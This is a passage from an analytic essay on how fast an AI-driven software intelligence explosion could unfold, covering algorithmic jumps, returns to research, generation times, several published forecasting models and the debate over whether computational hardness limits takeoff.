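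The last row applies if the jump comes long before AI can do research. In that case, better software doesn't add to research effort, so growth drops sharply and recovers only as companies hire more people. If research effort keeps growing at the rate that previously sustained an eight-month doubling time, the head start shrinks from 4.4 years to about 18 months over the following 4.4 years.

A jump that comes after AI research is automated saves less time, because progress is already fast by then. If automated researchers have cut the doubling time to one month, ordinary progress would produce a hundredfold gain in about five months with u − b = 0.1, and in about eight months with u − b = −0.1.

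The change is most abrupt if the jump carries AI past the point where it can do the research itself. Suppose this requires software 50 times as efficient as today's, which would take 3.8 years at the old pace. After a hundredfold jump, developers could get there as soon as they had trained a new model, and the doubling time might fall from eight months to one, even if r were below 1.

For this to happen, a jump of that size has to come during the last 4.4 years before automation. Historically, a given problem has had a 0.5% chance per year of improving from n² to n, which implies a chance of about 2% over that period. If AI made these discoveries ten times as frequent, the chance would be about 20%. Both figures err on the high side, because such an improvement on one problem need not make AI software as a whole a hundred times more efficient.

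*On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff* (niplav, 2024) gives a reason to expect a jump to arrive all at once. An algorithm that is 99% finished, like Yudkowsky's almost-working reactor, usually brings no benefit, so AI that searches for better versions of itself might gain nothing for a while and then a great deal. But niplav concedes that the surprising algorithms people find tend to be galactic, meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Also, unlike an ordinary program, a neural network usually works partly when it is only partly trained.

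### Better researchers and shorter cycles

The model so far treats better software as more copies of the same researcher. Software progress can also make each researcher smarter, so research labor may rise faster than efficiency. In November 2026, Davidson concluded from METR's report that this effect was much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores had produced a large increase in useful labor.

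If labor grows as A^1.5 instead of A, the exponent in the growth equation becomes 1.5u − b. With u = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the exponent rises from −0.1 to 0.15, so a hundredfold jump makes later growth twice as fast instead of slowing it down. Changing an uncertain assumption about the quality of AI researchers can therefore reverse the result.

Davidson also points out that if AI labor didn't cause the recent acceleration, progress must have started to require less effort, as it did when developers found that reinforcement learning worked. That change would also strengthen the feedback loop.

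The equation also makes the simplifying assumption that better software speeds up research immediately. In reality, developers have to find an improvement, train a new model and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

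If the first generation takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into eight months. But if every generation takes at least a month, growth never becomes infinite, though it can still be faster than exponential. This limit may make little practical difference, because three monthly generations with gains of 10-, 100- and 1,000-fold would still make software a million times more efficient.

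A jump in training efficiency can shorten the cycle. A developer could use a hundredfold gain to train the same model in one day rather than a hundred. It could instead keep the hundred-day run and get a much better model, but it can't get the full benefit of both.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimates

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) is the most detailed attempt to quantify a software explosion. Their simulation holds the stock of chips fixed and begins when AI can fully automate AI research. Three inputs largely determine the result.

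| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when AI takes over the research | 2- to 32-fold |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 |
| Room to improve before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude |

They ran the simulation many times with random values from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, software alone delivered more than three years' worth of AI progress in less than a year, and in about 20%, more than ten years' worth. A year's worth of progress here means the roughly tenfold gain that software and additional computing power together have recently produced each year. A hundredfold jump is therefore worth about two years of this combined progress, compared with 4.4 years of progress from software alone. It would also use up two of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude that remain.

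The range for r includes values that imply a slowdown and values that imply a sharp acceleration. If the probability is spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58% chance that r is above 1. Even if r starts above 1, it may not stay there, because the model assumes that research becomes less productive as software nears its limits.

Critics replied that the inputs are largely guesses. One reader thought the equations and simulations would lead most people to overestimate how much evidence lay behind the forecast, and found no evidence about the limits that determine how big the explosion would be. Davidson answered that stating the inputs explicitly lets others substitute their own. He also thought there was some evidence about the explosion's size. For example, few technologies have ever improved by ten orders of magnitude, so r could well fall below 1 before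 software improved that much.

He had interviewed people about how much more efficient than a human brain software could become, and asked others to review their guesses. But in a reply to critics, he agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than Davidson and Houlden had allowed for, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. The simulation is useful for working out what follows from a given belief about r, but the 60% figure is hardly more reliable than the guesses behind it.

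### The AI Futures Project's models

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* also relies heavily on guesswork. It estimated how long people alone would need for each stage of progress, and then how much faster AI would go. It estimated that people would need 95 years to get from an AI vastly better than any human researcher to superintelligence, which becomes about four and a half months at 250 times the human pace. The 80% interval for the 95 years ran from 2.4 years to a million years.

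The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a later model from the same group, focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In this model, an algorithmic jump would suddenly increase effective compute (physical computation multiplied by software efficiency), which would improve taste. The model's counterpart to r > 1 is a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last.

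In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% each takes at most about 70% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take 26 months in the median case, but just over three months if each took 70% as long as the one before.

The full model also includes more chips and better coding, so a takeoff can continue where taste alone would not sustain it. With the settings used by Eli Lifland, one of the modelers, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three. His overall estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out automated chip production and because companies with abundant AI labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

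His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo suggests why takeoff after a late jump could be extremely fast. If powerful AI takes longer to arrive, enormous computing power will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to succeed will probably use it inefficiently. That would leave both a large hardware overhang and a lot of room for better algorithms. In the model itself, however, earlier arrival tends to mean faster takeoff.

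Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in November 2026, after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate that AI has sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

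These revisions mostly concern when the feedback loop will close, and are weaker evidence about whether it will accelerate afterwards. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model of Davidson's in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if software progress can sustain an explosion. A model that misjudged the pace of the next three months so badly also deserves limited trust about the period after full automation, whether its forecasts are fast or slow.

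### Scale-dependent progress on a fixed stock of chips

The estimates of r partly rest on past efficiency gains, many of which grew as developers used more computation, and this matters for a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought uses early figures from Gundlach and colleagues to compare progress between 2017 and 2025 with and without growth in training runs. With training runs growing as they did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 operations, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

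The research effort behind both figures is the same, but it produced only half as many doublings at constant scale. An estimate of r based on the faster trend should therefore be about half as large when the chips are fixed. A value of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Even the 13-month figure comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer.

But the same evidence can support the opposite conclusion, because it makes the past a worse guide to the future. Forethought argues that if larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, many that were out of reach at 10^27 operations could be found in a takeoff that begins with runs of 10^32. We can't tell from the past average how many there would be.

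The speed of a takeoff depends on how thoroughly researchers have explored the algorithms that work at their current scale of computing power. If computing power has grown quickly just before AI takes over the research, many of these algorithms may still be undiscovered. But with a fixed stock of chips, researchers can't move to a larger scale once they run out of algorithms to find at this one.

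### Whether computational hardness rules out a fast takeoff

Some sceptics think that no such loop can run away, because designing a better mind is a hard computational problem. The best-known version of this argument comes from the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, who is still sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). In earlier posts he used chemistry as an example. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because the work grows so steeply with the size of the molecule.

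Naam supposed that a mind with intelligence 1 can create one with intelligence 2, and asked what happens if the difficulty of creating a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. On a natural reading, each new mind has intelligence 2 × √N, where N is the intelligence of its designer. The sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and never passes 4.

The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this result depends on fixed resources, whereas an AI can copy itself, use more computers or work for longer. If research accumulates, so that each mind builds on the last one's work, squared difficulty corresponds to u = 1 and b = 2 in the growth equation. Intelligence then grows linearly instead of levelling off. Naam would still be right that there is no explosion, since r is 0.5, but he would have assumed this value rather than derived it from complexity theory. Complexity theory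 describes how work grows with the size of a precisely defined problem, and "design a mind twice as intelligent" is not precisely defined.

Gwern also describes a broader version of the argument and rejects almost every step of it. In this version, most tasks that need intelligence are computationally hard, so even the best mind can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, gains only slightly more from doing so, and never gets far ahead.

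His most important reply is that people rarely need an exact answer to the worst case. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities whose length was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, is similar. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain is extremely hard in standard theoretical models, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicts the shapes of many natural proteins. Natural proteins are far from arbitrary, because evolution favored chains that fold reliably.

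People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow markers on the floor. An AI researcher has similar freedom. It only has to find a better network for a task, not the best possible one, and it can choose a design that is easy to train.

Gwern also replies that faster machines and better code help, but how much depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A thousandfold speedup lets a method that takes n² steps handle inputs about 32 times as large, but lets one that takes 2ⁿ steps handle only ten more items. If a necessary step in AI research took exponential time and had no useful approximation, faster hardware alone would not overcome the bottleneck.

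Gwern's other replies concern the value of small advantages. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 476 points above world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak, which implies an expected score of about 94% in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess is computationally hard, but that didn't keep people and machines at a similar level.

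These replies convincingly rebut the claim that hard problems will keep AI close to human ability, but they don't show that AI would pass that level quickly. In Gwern's own comparison, a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and humans have transformed the planet despite what he takes to be diminishing returns to each neuron. But evolution took millions of years to add those neurons. The speed of an AI takeoff depends on r, the generation time and the remaining bottlenecks, and proving that a problem is NP-complete doesn't determine any of these.

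### What each combination implies

Bottlenecks in research partly determine r. If experiments become scarce as AI labor grows, the exponent u falls, and r can start above 1 but soon drop below it. In the table below, r is its value when AI first takes over the research. Strong bottlenecks are those that take hold soon afterwards, and weak ones are those that take hold only after AI far exceeds human ability.

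*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* expects that AI systems that learn slowly will also improve themselves slowly, until industrial growth makes it possible to build new models about a thousand times faster by around 2050. But at any time before then, someone could make a rare breakthrough and invent an efficient way for AI to keep learning from experience. Takeoff could then follow very quickly, because the computing power would already exist.

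| Large jumps | r at automation | Other bottlenecks | Likely takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Above 1 | Weak | Very fast, with several abrupt steps, possibly within months |
| Common | Above 1 | Strong | A short burst, then a pace set by chips and experiments |
| Common | Below 1 | Weak | Rapid steps with slower progress between them |
| Common | Below 1 | Strong | Mostly gradual, because few jumps affect the limiting step |
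| Rare | Above 1 | Weak | Fast but fairly smooth, through many modest gains |
| Rare | Above 1 | Strong | Early acceleration that levels off until developers add chips |
| Rare | Below 1 | Weak | Gradual, unless a late jump on the decisive step carries AI most of the way |
| Rare | Below 1 | Strong | Slow, at a pace set by investment and industrial growth |
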